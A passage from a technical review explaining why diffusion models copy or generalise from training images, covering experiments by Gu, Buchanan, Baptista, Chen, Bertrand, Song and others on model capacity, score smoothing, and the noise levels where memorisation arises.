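Gu and colleagues also restricted a network without changing its architecture. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, on 400 photographs from ten classes, with the class name in each caption. When they trained all the parameters of its U-Net, 47 per cent of the samples were copies. They then used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction of limited rank, where the rank sets how many numbers training can adjust. The copy rate was 9 per cent at rank 1,024 and 5 per cent at rank 256, and they found no copies at rank 16. With 2,000 photographs, even training all the parameters gave a copy rate of only 0.2 per cent. Because the network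 and its starting weights stayed the same, this is a cleaner test of restricting the functions a network can learn than a comparison between architectures, although a low-rank correction may also take longer to fit the data.

### A threshold that theory can predict

It is hard to say exactly which functions a class of real networks contains. Buchanan and colleagues avoid this problem by training a denoiser with an explicit formula instead of a network. Their data come from K Gaussian clusters, and the formula is the optimal denoiser for a mixture of M Gaussians, with the M centres and a shared variance as trainable parameters. This class contains the population denoiser when M = K and the empirical minimiser when M = N, since a centre can then sit on each of the N training examples and the variance can shrink to zero.

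Their hypothesis is that a trained denoiser copies exactly when the partially memorising denoiser with M examples has a lower training loss than the population denoiser. At a single noise level, setting the two excess losses given above equal to each other yields the crossover

M/N = 1 − σ²/(C(s² + σ²))

For example, when C = 2 and σ = s, copying becomes the better strategy once M exceeds three quarters of N. Training averages over many noise levels, so the crossover depends on how much weight each level receives, but it remains proportional to N.

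To test this, Buchanan and colleagues trained denoisers for many combinations of N, d and K and recorded the smallest M at which at least half the samples were copies. They then fitted a single weighting of the noise levels to match the predicted crossovers to these values. With that weighting, the predicted crossover was M = 0.8N in every case, which was within one or two components of the observed value on average, including for combinations not used in the fit. Because they chose the weighting to match the data, the theory does not explain the value 0.8. The experiment tests the theory through the proportionality to N, which the theory predicts under any weighting. They saw a similar change from new samples to copies with synthetic images made by colouring templates of clothing.

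At M = 0.8N, the class does not contain the empirical minimiser, which needs N components. The denoiser still copies, because a function that copies some of the data has a lower training loss than one that generalises. The first premise is therefore too strict if it is read as requiring the class to contain the minimiser itself. The class only needs to contain a copying function with a lower training loss than the smooth alternatives.

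The threshold is a number of Gaussian components, each with d adjustable numbers, and it does not carry over to the weights of a U-Net. *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (2025) finds a different threshold in another simplified model, where copying begins when parameters outnumber training examples.

Ordinary networks show the same general pattern without such a precise threshold. According to *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), they learn a smoother function than the empirical score, but capture more of the score's sharp changes as their capacity increases. *Provable Separations* reports an experiment with networks trained on data from eight Gaussian clusters. Wider networks fitted the true distribution better when trained on 10,000 examples, but with only 3,200, wide networks copied training examples heavily and fitted the distribution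 much worse.

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* also tests whether making a trained network smaller reduces copying. The network was a transformer trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Removing the 20 per cent of its attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) that contributed least at low noise, then training it a little more, lowered the copy rate from 74 to 69 per cent and improved FID slightly, from 15.5 to 15.1. Removing heads at random lowered the copy rate a little further, to 67 per cent, but worsened FID to 17.1. Selecting the heads therefore protected image quality but did not reduce copying more than random removal did. More than two thirds of the samples were still copies, so the pruned network evidently had enough capacity left to memorise.

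### The rectangle experiment

If having too few parameters were the only thing that kept networks from memorising, a small enough network would never copy its training images, however long it trained. Baptista and colleagues trained U-Nets with between roughly 10,000 and 10 million parameters on two black 64×64-pixel images, one with a white square in the top left corner and the other with the square in the bottom right. Every 1,000 training steps, they generated 100 images from each network, rounded every pixel to black or white, and counted how many images exactly matched a training image.

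Every network eventually produced only copies, and the larger ones got there sooner. In a separate run on the same two images, the samples after 6,000, 10,000 and 20,000 epochs included clean images that were not in the training set. After 50,000 epochs, all 16 samples were copies. The researchers compared network sizes again with eight images containing rectangles of various sizes and positions, and saw similar behaviour.

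Even the smallest network eventually copied its training data, so all of the networks could represent a copying function. They did not copy for most of training because training had not yet found such a function, and network size affected how long that took. Baptista and colleagues conjecture that a larger network has more parameter settings that match the minimiser, so training is more likely to find one.

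Two simple images are easy to store, so the experiment with the rectangles cannot show that 10,000 parameters would suffice for a real dataset. Evidence that the class itself can prevent copying has to come from cases such as the mixture denoisers with few components. The rectangles do show that when networks of different sizes are compared after a fixed amount of training, slow learning can look like a lack of capacity. The same problem could affect the researchers' two-dimensional experiment. They trained networks with 508, 5,068 and 69,388 parameters on 20 points for 200,000 epochs, and the larger networks produced samples closer to the training points. Twenty points in the plane are only 40 numbers, so even the smallest network had ample room to store them. It may have been unable to form steep enough functions, or it may have needed more time.

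Marion and Wu trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and, in a separate comparison, varied the training set from 2,048 to 16,384 images. They took memorisation to start when the loss on test images began to separate from the loss on training images. Larger networks started memorising earlier, as with the rectangles, but before that they came closer to the true distribution than smaller networks did. Enlarging the network and shrinking the training set both brought memorisation forward, but a larger network improved fidelity while a smaller training set reduced it, so the ratio of capacity to data is not all that matters. Marion and Wu conclude that standard networks have the capacity to memorise, and that large-scale models avoid it mainly because the training time needed to memorise grows with the dataset.

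An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports them on capacity. They gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own label and trained a network to generate images from the labels. Within 12,000 epochs, more than 65 per cent of its samples were copies. Without labels, the same kind of network produced no copies in as many epochs. The labels added some parameters, since the network learns a separate list of numbers for each one. They also made the problem much easier, because a network with labels only has to recall the image that belongs to each one, while a network without them must also work out which of the 50,000 images lies behind the noise.

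## How does smoothing the score produce new samples?

The two training examples at −1 and +1 are enough to show which departures from the empirical minimiser produce new samples. At low noise, the exact denoiser for these examples, tanh(x/σ²), is almost a jump from −1 to +1 at x = 0. In *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, Chen (2025) replaced the jump with a straight line and solved the resulting sampling equation.

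### A ramp in place of the jump

Chen's function stays flat for a distance δ on the inner side of each training example and rises in a straight line between the two flat parts. Written as a denoiser, it is

D(x, σ) = −1 if x ≤ −(1 − δ)
D(x, σ) = x/(1 − δ) if −(1 − δ) < x < 1 − δ
D(x, σ) = +1 if x ≥ 1 − δ

with δ = κσ for some constant κ. (Chen works with the score and with t = σ².) A smaller κ means shorter flat parts and more smoothing. The formula applies at noise levels below 1/κ, where the flat parts do not yet meet.

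On the sloping part, the sampling equation dx/dσ = (x − D)/σ becomes

dx/dσ = −κx/(1 − κσ)

and its solution is x = c(1 − κσ), where c is a constant. As σ falls to zero, x moves in a straight line to c. The denoiser's estimate on this path is x/(1 − κσ) = c, so the estimate is correct from the start and never changes. A path that starts at x₀ with noise level σ₀ therefore ends at x₀/(1 − κσ₀).

On the flat part near +1, the estimate is +1, and the path's distance from +1 shrinks in proportion to σ, as it does with the exact minimiser. The boundary between the flat part and the slope, at x = 1 − κσ, also approaches +1 in proportion to σ, so no path crosses it. Every path that starts on a flat part therefore ends on a training example, and every path that starts on the slope ends between the examples. This agrees with the flow map in Chen's paper.

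Starting from x = 0.3 at σ = 1, the path ends at 0.6 with the ramp and κ = 0.5, rather than at +1 as with the exact denoiser.

### How many samples are new, and how new are they?

Suppose we use the exact denoiser down to a noise level σ₀ and the ramp below it. At σ₀ the moving points have the distribution of the noisy training data. A point that came from +1 sits at x = 1 − σ₀z, where z is standard normal, and it lies on the slope if z exceeds κ. (At low noise, it almost never lands beyond the slope, near −1.) The share of samples that end between the examples is therefore about Φ(−κ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

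Smoothing also raises the training loss. For a point on the slope, the ramp's estimate differs from the exact one by σ(z − κ)/(1 − κσ). Squaring this and averaging over z gives, at low noise, an excess loss of σ² times

∫ (z − κ)² φ(z) dz over z > κ, which equals (1 + κ²)Φ(−κ) − κφ(κ)

where φ is the normal density. Chen derives the same limit.

| κ | Samples between the examples | Excess loss divided by σ² |
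|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.006 |
| 1.2 | 12% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.21 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |

In the last row, the denoiser returns x itself everywhere between the examples, so the half of the noisy points that fell there do not move. The other half return to a training example. For comparison, the population denoiser of the Gaussian cluster in the previous section has an excess loss of about 1 per pixel value in these units.

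These percentages count every sample that is not exactly a training example, however close it is. The distance from a new sample to the training example it came from is σ₀(z − κ)/(1 − κσ₀), so it shrinks with the starting noise. At κ = 0.5 and σ₀ = 0.1, the average distance is 0.07, on a line where the examples are 2 apart. By the 1/3 rule for copies, a sample is new only if it lands between −0.5 and 0.5, so the path that ended at 0.6 counts as a copy. At the same κ, the share of new samples under this rule is 10 per cent if the ramp takes over at σ₀ = 0.5, 1.2 per cent at σ₀ = 0.25, and less than one in ten million at σ₀ = 0.1. The smoothing produces samples that are clearly different from the training data only if it is already in place when the noise is comparable to the gap between examples.

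Chen compares the ramp's output with a uniform distribution on the line from −1 to +1, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution accounts for another. The divergence is infinite for the exact minimiser because its samples lie on only two points. Chen proves that it is finite for the ramp, but the bound grows roughly as 1/(3σ₀²) when σ₀ is small. The ramp's samples therefore cover the whole interval, but very thinly in the middle when σ₀ is small.

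The same calculation works for N equally spaced examples on a line. Every example except the two at the ends has a neighbour on each side, so for large N the share of new samples and the excess loss are both about twice the values in the table.

### Why might a network learn the ramp?

Nothing so far explains why training would produce this shape. Chen's explanation starts from weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of a network's weights, and from a result about the simplest networks. A two-layer ReLU network with one input computes

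f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ) + c

Each unit of this network adds one kink to the graph of f, where the slope changes by |aᵢwᵢ|. The weight penalty on the unit is (aᵢ² + wᵢ²)/2. Multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by a positive number and dividing aᵢ by the same number leaves f unchanged, so this rescaling can reduce the penalty until |aᵢ| = |wᵢ|, where it equals |aᵢwᵢ|. The smallest penalty for representing a function is therefore about equal to the total change in its slope, with increases and decreases both counted as positive. This total is ∫|f″(x)| dx, the function's *total curvature*.

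Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) prove in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* that, with unlimited units, the smallest penalty for a function f is exactly the larger of ∫|f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|. For the scores considered here, the second quantity is never larger than the first, and Chen's network removes it anyway by including an unpenalised linear term.

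The slope of the exact score rises from −1/σ² to about 1/σ⁴ at the midpoint and falls back again, so the score's total curvature is 2/σ⁴, or 20,000 at σ = 0.1. The ramp's score has a total curvature of 2/(σ²(1 − κσ)), which is 211 at the same noise level with κ = 0.5.

Chen then asks which function has the least total curvature among all those whose excess loss, divided by σ², is below some small ε. Near each training example, such a function must have a slope close to −1/σ², because most noisy points land there and a very different slope would raise the loss too much. The score must be negative just to the right of −1, pointing back towards −1, and positive just to the left of +1, so its slope must be above zero somewhere in between. Going from −1/σ² to above zero and back takes a total curvature of nearly 2/σ², and the ramp's total curvature is only slightly more than that when σ is small.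 Chen proves that the ramp's curvature is within a factor of 1 + 8√ε of the minimum at all sufficiently low noise levels.

The proof requires ε < 0.015, which in Chen's theorem means κ must be at least about 1.9. It therefore covers only ramps for which at most 3 per cent of samples end between the examples. At κ = 1.9, by the 1/3 rule, no choice of σ₀ makes more than about 1.2 per cent of the samples new. Near the edge of this range the factor is almost 2, so the theorem also locates the minimum only roughly.

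The proof does not cover strong smoothing, and its conclusion fails there. At κ = 0.5 the permitted excess loss is 0.21. A score with a slope of −0.54/σ² near the examples, instead of −1/σ², has the same loss as the ramp but only a little over half its curvature. A network that minimised total curvature within that loss limit would therefore not learn the ramp.

Even within the theorem's range, low curvature does not guarantee new samples. The ramp is what results from averaging the jump over a window that extends a distance 1 − κσ on either side of x, so the window widens as the noise falls. Suppose instead that the window has a fixed half-width w. On the slope the denoiser is then x/w, and the sampling path follows

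x ∝ σ^(1 − 1/w)

If w is less than 1, x grows as σ falls, until the path reaches a flat part and ends on a training example. If w is greater than 1, every path converges to the midpoint, so the sampler produces only the average of the two examples. New samples spread along the line only because the ramp's window approaches half the gap as σ approaches 0.

A fixed window with w = 5/6 gives a score with a curvature of 2.4/σ², which is 20 per cent above the ramp's at very low noise. For ε = 0.01, the steps of Chen's proof show that the minimum curvature is at least 1.6/σ², so this score is within a factor of 1.5 of the minimum, while the theorem's factor for the ramp is 1.8. Its excess loss divided by σ² also vanishes as σ falls. But sampling with this score copies the training data, so a score with near-minimal curvature can lead to either copying or interpolation.

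Savarese and colleagues found a similar freedom in ordinary curve fitting. They trained networks with 20 and 100 units to pass through the same ten points with a small weight penalty. Both networks reached the lowest possible penalty, but with different functions, because a gradual change in slope is penalised no more than an abrupt change of the same size.

Chen's experiments give better evidence for the ramp itself. Chen trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units on the two-point score at σ² = 0.05, using several strengths of weight decay, and the learned functions closely matched ramps. The matching values of δ, which Chen tuned by hand, fell from 0.65 to 0.35 as weight decay increased. At this noise level, those values correspond to κ between 2.9 and 1.5, which means that between 0.2 and 6 per cent of samples would end between the examples. These networks smooth the score, but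 most samples would still be copies if the ramp took over at that noise level.

### Spreading along the data and contracting towards it

In one dimension, smoothing the score does little more than adding noise to the training data would. The two differ when the data occupy only part of the space. Suppose the two examples are at (−1, 0, …, 0) and (1, 0, …, 0) in d dimensions. The exact denoiser returns a weighted average of them, so its output is zero in every coordinate after the first. Sampling therefore shrinks those coordinates in proportion to σ.

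Chen applies the ramp only to the first coordinate. The equations for the coordinates are independent, so the first one behaves exactly as before while the rest still go to zero. Samples end on the line through the training data, and some fall between the examples. By contrast, stopping the exact sampler early gives training examples with noise in all d directions.

The curvature argument also applies to this case, because the score is linear in the other coordinates and so has no curvature along them. For the theorem in d dimensions, Chen measures curvature along every straight line and takes the largest value. This measure differs from the weight penalty of a two-layer network with many inputs. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) studies the measure that corresponds to that penalty. The link between weight decay and smoothing is therefore weaker in many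 dimensions than in one.

Chen ran the sampler on four equally spaced points on a line in the plane, starting from σ₀² = 0.02. With the exact score, the samples collapsed onto the four points. With the ramp, they contracted onto the line but stayed spread out along it, and their density closely followed the formula. A network trained with weight decay at all noise levels behaved much more like the ramp than like the exact score. The ramp in this experiment had κ = 1.2, well outside the range of the near-optimality theorem.

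Straight-line interpolation introduces errors when the data lie on a curve. Chen trained networks without weight decay on 4, 8 or 16 points equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. The samples lay close to the straight segments between neighbouring points, tracing a polygon instead of the circle. The middle of each side lies 0.29 inside the circle with 4 points, 0.08 with 8 and 0.02 with 16, so the error falls quickly as examples are added. Similar networks, trained on 36 or 64 points from part of a sphere in a 20-dimensional space, also produced samples that spread along the surface between the training points.

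### Smoothing the density or its logarithm

There is an older way to get new samples from a finite dataset, which is to blur the data themselves. *Kernel density estimation* places a small Gaussian on every training example, and sampling from it means choosing an example and adding noise. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why smoothing a score behaves so differently. Let k be a smoothing kernel that has the same shape at every point, and let k ∗ f denote the average of f over the kernel. Averaging and differentiation can then change places:

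k ∗ ∇ log p_σ = ∇(k ∗ log p_σ)

Smoothing the score therefore means smoothing the logarithm of the density. For the two examples in the plane, log p_σ(x, y) is a function of x alone plus the term −y²/2σ². Smoothing with a Gaussian kernel of width h turns this term into −(y² + h²)/2σ². The added h² is constant and drops out of the gradient, so the distribution stays as narrow in the y direction as before. Smoothing the density itself with the same kernel would increase its variance in that direction from σ² to σ² + h².

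Farghly and colleagues prove this for data on any flat subspace. A kernel that smooths in every direction has exactly the same effect as one that smooths only parallel to the subspace, even though nobody has told it where the subspace is. For a curved surface the equality is only approximate. With enough data, they bound the difference between the two resulting distributions by roughly

(K/ρ)(m + 1)

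where m is the dimension of the surface and K is the typical distance by which the kernel moves a point towards or away from it. The *reach* ρ measures how gently the surface bends, and for a sphere it is the radius.

The theorem requires smoothing so light that the kernel never moves a point off the surface by more than ρ/96. A Gaussian kernel of width h in d dimensions typically moves a point off the surface by about h√(d − m). For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values and a surface of much lower dimension, that is about 55h, so h would have to be below about ρ/5,300 to keep even the typical displacement within the limit. Farghly and colleagues acknowledge the need for light smoothing as a limitation and do not derive a bound on how well the smoothed model generalises.

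Their theorem also describes something slightly different from Chen's sampling path, namely the density whose score matches the smoothed score at one low noise level. A sampler reaches this density if it takes enough *corrector steps*, which are extra random steps at a fixed noise level. For Chen's ramp, the density at the midpoint is exp(−κ/2σ) times its value at either training example. With κ = 0.5, that is 8 per cent at σ = 0.1 but about 10⁻¹¹ at σ = 0.01. Enough corrector steps at very low noise would move the new samples back to the training examples, whereas the deterministic sampler leaves them where they are, so whether a smoothed score leads to copying can depend on the sampler as well as on the score.

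Farghly and colleagues compared the two kinds of smoothing on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, to convert each image into a list of 32 numbers. As they smoothed the score more, the samples stopped matching training images but still looked like 4s. When they smoothed the density instead, the samples deteriorated quickly, and their distance from the full set of 4s grew exactly as fast as their distance from the training images.

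### When the averages are bad

All these constructions make new samples by averaging training examples, and an average of realistic images need not be realistic. Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, built a generator that makes the averaging explicit. It has no network and needs no training. They draw M random perturbations ε₁, …, ε_M once, and replace the empirical minimiser by

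D(x, σ) = (1/M) Σₘ D_N(x + hεₘ, σ)

where h sets the amount of smoothing. At low noise, D_N returns the training example nearest to the point it receives. If x is well inside one example's region, all M perturbed points have the same nearest example and the average is that example. Near a boundary, some perturbed points fall on the other side, and D is a mixture of neighbouring examples. The sampler's last step lands on the denoiser's estimate, and Scarvelis and colleagues prove that with small enough steps every sample is an average of M training examples, where the same example may appear more than once. With the two examples at −1 and +1 and M = 4, the only possible outputs are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) takes up the same smoothed formula as a way to avoid memorisation.

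The sampler is more likely to produce averages of examples that lie close together, because the weight of each group falls as its members spread out. This helps when the data lie on a gently curved surface and the examples are dense, since an average of near neighbours then lies close to the surface. Scarvelis and colleagues tested the effect of h with 500 training points from a checkerboard pattern in the plane. They compared the output with 5,000 true samples using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points has to move to match the other. As h increased, the distance fell at first because the samples filled gaps between nearby training points. With more smoothing, the distance rose steeply, and at h = 1 the samples had spread into the empty squares.

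The same trade-off appeared when Farghly and colleagues smoothed the score of points sampled from a circle with a wavy edge. Light smoothing preserved the waves, heavier smoothing produced a plain circle, and still heavier smoothing sent all the samples to the centre. This last outcome is the two-dimensional version of what a window with w > 1 does to the two points on a line. The best amount of smoothing depends on the size of the details the samples should keep, which the training examples alone may not determine.

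Averaging the pixels of images works only if the pictures line up. Scarvelis and colleagues generated 128 × 128 pixel images of butterflies from museum photographs in which the insects have similar positions. Their samples scored 0.011 on the Kernel Inception Distance, a metric similar to FID for which lower is better, compared with 0.022 for a diffusion model that had trained for more than five hours. However, the generated butterflies had softer details than the real ones, and a low score does not rule out copying. The researchers consider averages of training images unsuitable for most real image data because they usually do not look like real images.

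Farghly and colleagues' experiments in pixel space support this view. The researchers used ten images along a curve of gradually changing digits and smoothed the score equally in all directions. FID improved at first, then worsened steeply as the samples became blurred. A kernel that smoothed only along the curve avoided most of the blur, but building it required knowing the curve. In another test, the images showed a single bright spot at different positions around a circle. With broad, overlapping spots, smoothing along the curve gave new images close to the true ones, but with narrow spots the samples moved further away. Averaging two images with narrow spots in different places gives an image with two faint spots instead of one spot halfway between them.

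Averaging can work better in a representation other than pixels. Scarvelis and colleagues trained an autoencoder on photographs of faces, with a penalty that encourages its codes to lie on a low-dimensional surface, and averaged the codes instead of the pixels. After they discarded samples identical to training codes, the trained decoder turned the remaining averages into plausible and varied faces. The results were better than those of a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generative model, but worse than those of the best diffusion models of the time.

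Another method makes the weights of the empirical minimiser more equal, so that several nearby examples influence the estimate. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* does this with a *temperature* T, which changes the denoiser in the two-point case from tanh(x/σ²) to tanh(x/(Tσ²)). A constant temperature only delays the copying, because the function still turns into a jump as σ goes to zero. The paper therefore proposes raising the temperature as the noise level falls, but not so far that distant examples influence the estimate and the samples no longer look like real images.

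In all these cases smoothing fills a gap between training examples. If the true distribution also has a gap there, the new samples are errors. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from three narrow Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The midpoint between two neighbouring centres is ten standard deviations from both, so true samples essentially never occur there. Yet some of the 100 million samples they generated fell between the clusters. The network had learned a smooth version of the steep change in the population score between one cluster and the next.

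More training data made these samples rarer, and so did moving the third centre from 3 to 4. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the false samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

Aithal and colleagues found similar errors in images. In one dataset, each picture contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but a small fraction of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some hands with extra or missing fingers. None of these images is a copy of a training image, so they would pass a test for novelty, but they have zero or negligible probability under the true distribution.

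## Where do trained networks depart from the exact minimiser?

Researchers constructed Chen's ramp and the other smoothed denoisers by hand. Experiments can test whether a trained network resembles them by comparing the network directly with the exact minimiser for its training set, which the formula for D_N gives.

### Random targets do not explain the difference

Smoothing may not be needed to explain why networks depart from D_N. In training, the target at a noisy point x is the single image yᵢ from which x was made, and D_N(x, σ) is the average of such targets. John Vastola proposed that the randomness of these targets helps models to generalise. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*. Their noisy points have the form tyᵢ + (1 − t)n. Dividing by t gives a noisy image at level σ = (1 − t)/t. The noise levels below use this conversion.

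A target is random only where several training images could plausibly have produced x. For CIFAR-10, Bertrand and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the direction from x to the exact estimate with the direction from x to the actual target, and the two almost coincided below about σ = 4. In two-dimensional toy data, the two directions differed until much later in sampling. Cosine similarity is a lenient measure here because both directions contain the same noise. For data with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 0.9 even at pure noise. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* instead measures the weights that the exact estimate gives to the training images. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the largest weight averages about 0.95 at σ = 2.25, which leaves little randomness in the target below that noise level.

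Bertrand and colleagues then trained networks on less random targets. For each noisy image, they estimated D_N from M training images, always including the one to which the noise had been added. They proved that this estimate is correct on average and varies less than the usual target. FID did not get worse on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of faces with M = 128, 256 and 1,000, and it improved slightly as M grew.

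Copying barely affects FID, so this result alone does not show that the networks still generalised. The targets also remained somewhat random, because 1,000 images drawn from 50,000 will usually miss the few others that could plausibly have produced the noisy input. A simpler argument is that random targets do not stop a network from copying, since Gu and colleagues' networks also had them and still copied small training sets.

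### Copying depends on intermediate noise levels

Bertrand and colleagues also measured how far trained networks were from the exact function. They trained a U-Net with 34 million parameters on sets of between 10 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, for 50,000 steps per set. The network matched the exact function closely when trained on 10 images, but the error grew with more images, mainly around σ = 5.7 and as σ approached zero.

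The error near zero noise is large partly because it is measured in velocity. A flow matching network predicts a velocity equal to the denoiser's estimate minus the current point, all divided by 1 − t. Small errors in the estimate therefore become large errors in the velocity as t approaches 1. For the Gaussian cluster discussed earlier, even the population denoiser would have a squared velocity error of about 1 per pixel value in this limit.

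To find out which of the two errors leads to new images, Bertrand and colleagues denoised 256 noise images with the exact minimiser down to a chosen noise level, then switched to the trained network. When they switched at σ = 4 or higher, the samples were as far from the training set as those generated by the network alone. When they switched at σ = 1.5, the results were almost the same as with the exact minimiser throughout. The network's errors below σ = 1.5 therefore cannot produce a new image if the path has already settled on a training image.

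*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* reaches a similar conclusion by switching between two networks during sampling, one trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the other on all 50,000. The table gives the share of 256 samples that were copies when one network replaced the other for part of the noise range.

| Noise levels handled by the other network | 1,000-image network | 50,000-image network |
|---|---|---|
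| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| Above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| Below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

The researchers also gave each denoiser noisy test images and checked whether its one-step estimate was a copy of a training image. Below σ = 0.3, the exact minimiser for the 1,000 images returned copies almost every time. The network trained on the same images returned copies most often between σ = 1.1 and 5.3, where the rate peaked at 26 per cent, and almost never at very low noise. Yet most of its finished samples were copies.

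*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* bases its explanation on the thin shells that noisy points form around the training images. At low noise, a noisy test image lies outside every shell, so training has barely constrained the network's output there. At high noise, noisy test images fall within the shells, but the exact estimate is a blend of many training images. At intermediate noise, the shells still cover noisy test images, and the exact estimate is already close to a single training image. A network that fits its training data in this range therefore learns to turn unfamiliar noisy images into training images.

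If so, leaving this range out of training should reduce copying. For a network trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, skipping all noise levels from 1 to 5 cut the copy rate from 78.8 to 0.7 per cent and improved FID from 3.72 to 2.35. The sampler still passes through these levels, so the network has to rely there on what it learned at higher and lower noise. With 1,024 photographs of faces, skipping a similar range cut the copy rate from 75 to 9 per cent.

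Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, found a related effect in larger models without counting copies. They compared denoising errors on training and validation images, using networks trained on CIFAR and ImageNet. The relative gap between the two errors was greatest at intermediate noise and fell sharply on either side. It grew with training time and model size and was smaller for larger datasets.

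Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters (2026), in *Where Flow Matching Leaks*, found the same pattern in music. They trained a 410-million-parameter transformer on about 200 hours of classical piano, then divided the difference between held-out and training error by the sum of the two errors. This ratio was smallest at both ends of the noise range and peaked at 0.09, between σ = 0.67 and σ = 1. The peak was 0.06 for a network with 140 million parameters and 0.12 for one with 880 million.

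The gap appeared in the first epochs, while the validation loss was still falling. A small classifier given the errors at 11 noise levels distinguished training excerpts from held-out ones with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experiment shows that the model retains information about its training data, but it doesn't show that the model generates copies.

Sesmat and colleagues also derived a formula for the peak's position that depends only on the covariances of the noise and the data. It puts the peak where the noisy input is least correlated with the velocity. The prediction matched the measurements to within their grid spacing on three music datasets, but failed for photographs of faces. Their proof concerns the absolute gap in loss for linear regression on Gaussian data. In that setting the loss is proportional to the gap, so the ratio they measured would have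 no peak. Explaining the agreement for music therefore relies on their less formal argument about nonlinear networks.

### Inside and outside the shells

The same shells are central to Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*. They argue that a network fits the minimiser inside the shells, where training noise places its inputs, and departs from it elsewhere. They call this *selective underfitting*. In d dimensions, a noisy version of yᵢ lies at a distance of about σ√d from it, so the ratio

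r = ‖x − yᵢ‖/(σ√d)

is close to 1 for noisy training images. Song and colleagues followed the sampling paths of a large transformer trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, and at each point they took the training image whose ratio was closest to 1. The ratio started near 1 but soon rose above it.

To see how a path leaves the shells, suppose it is heading for a new image that differs from the nearest training image by 0.25 per pixel value (as a root mean square). If the point on the path looks like a noisy version of the new image, its ratio to that training image is

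r = √(1 + (0.25/σ)²)

This is 1.03 at σ = 1, 1.41 at σ = 0.25 and 5.1 at σ = 0.05. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, the random variation in r is only about 0.013, so the path is already outside the shell at σ = 1. As the noise falls, the shell shrinks around the training image while the path approaches a different point. Every path that ends at a new image must leave the shells, so leaving them cannot by itself explain why the image is new, and the explanation has to come from the network's output outside the shells.

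Song and colleagues measured the squared difference between learned and empirical scores for four sizes of transformer. As the networks grew, the difference shrank on noisy training images but increased on sampling paths. They saw the same split in a small example with 100 points from a 20-dimensional Gaussian. The learned score converged to the empirical score on noisy training points, but approached the population score over the true distribution as a whole.

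The split also helps explain *classifier-free guidance*, a common method that improves samples by exaggerating the difference between a model's predictions with and without a class label. On noisy training images, the exact predictions with and without the label are nearly identical at most noise levels, because the noisy image already determines which training image it came from. If the network matched the exact minimiser everywhere, guidance would have almost no effect. But on sampling paths, the network's two predictions differ substantially.

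Another of their experiments is less convincing. Song and colleagues added noise to 200 training images and let the largest network finish the denoising. Below about σ = 4, the nearest training image to the result was consistently the original. They take this as evidence that the network had memorised it, but the test needs a comparison with held-out images, because a network that generalised perfectly could give the same result. Suppose the data are Gaussian with 4,096 independent coordinates of unit variance, the same number as in the compressed images these networks use. Sampling with the population score from a training image noised to σ = 4 gives a result whose correlation with the original is only 0.24. The original is still the nearest training image, because the correlation with any of the other 1.28 million is very unlikely to exceed 0.1.

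Kaiser and Kollmann made such a comparison with other networks. The exact minimiser has almost no error on noisy training images at low noise, so a network that matched it there would do far better on training images than on validation images. In their results, the gap between training and validation images nearly disappears at low noise, so these networks do not fit the minimiser closely even inside the shells.

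Song and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from changing the noisy inputs on which the network learns the exact minimiser. In every run, the function to learn was the minimiser for a fixed set of 100,000 ImageNet images. Ordinary training makes the noisy inputs from those images too. In other runs, they made the inputs from a larger set, up to the whole of ImageNet, but still took the targets only from the 100,000. Networks trained on the ordinary inputs generated new images, while those trained on inputs from a much larger set copied the 100,000. This happened with both a transformer and a U-Net.

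Both networks could therefore represent a function that copies from 100,000 images. Ordinary training did not produce that function because it left the networks' outputs outside the shells almost unconstrained. The targets were random draws in these runs too, which is further evidence that random targets do not prevent copying. Song and colleagues leave open why the unconstrained outputs make good images.

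### Smoothing in a loose sense

Selective underfitting resembles Chen's ramp, which agrees with the exact denoiser near the training examples and departs from it between them. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* also interprets the difference between the learned and empirical scores as smoothing. On noisy training images at σ = 0.01, the cosine between the two scores averaged 0.74 for CIFAR-10 and was much closer to 1 for a small set of cat pictures. The paper attributes the lower CIFAR-10 value to overlapping shells in the larger dataset, which would make the exact score irregular. But at σ = 0.01 each shell has a radius of only about 0.55, and *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* reports that the CIFAR-10 shells are separate below about σ = 0.2.

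Averaging the exact denoiser over nearby inputs could produce this cosine only if the average extended as far as other training images. Inside a separate shell, the local average is still yᵢ, as in Scarvelis and colleagues' generator, so the smoothed score points straight at yᵢ and the cosine is 1.

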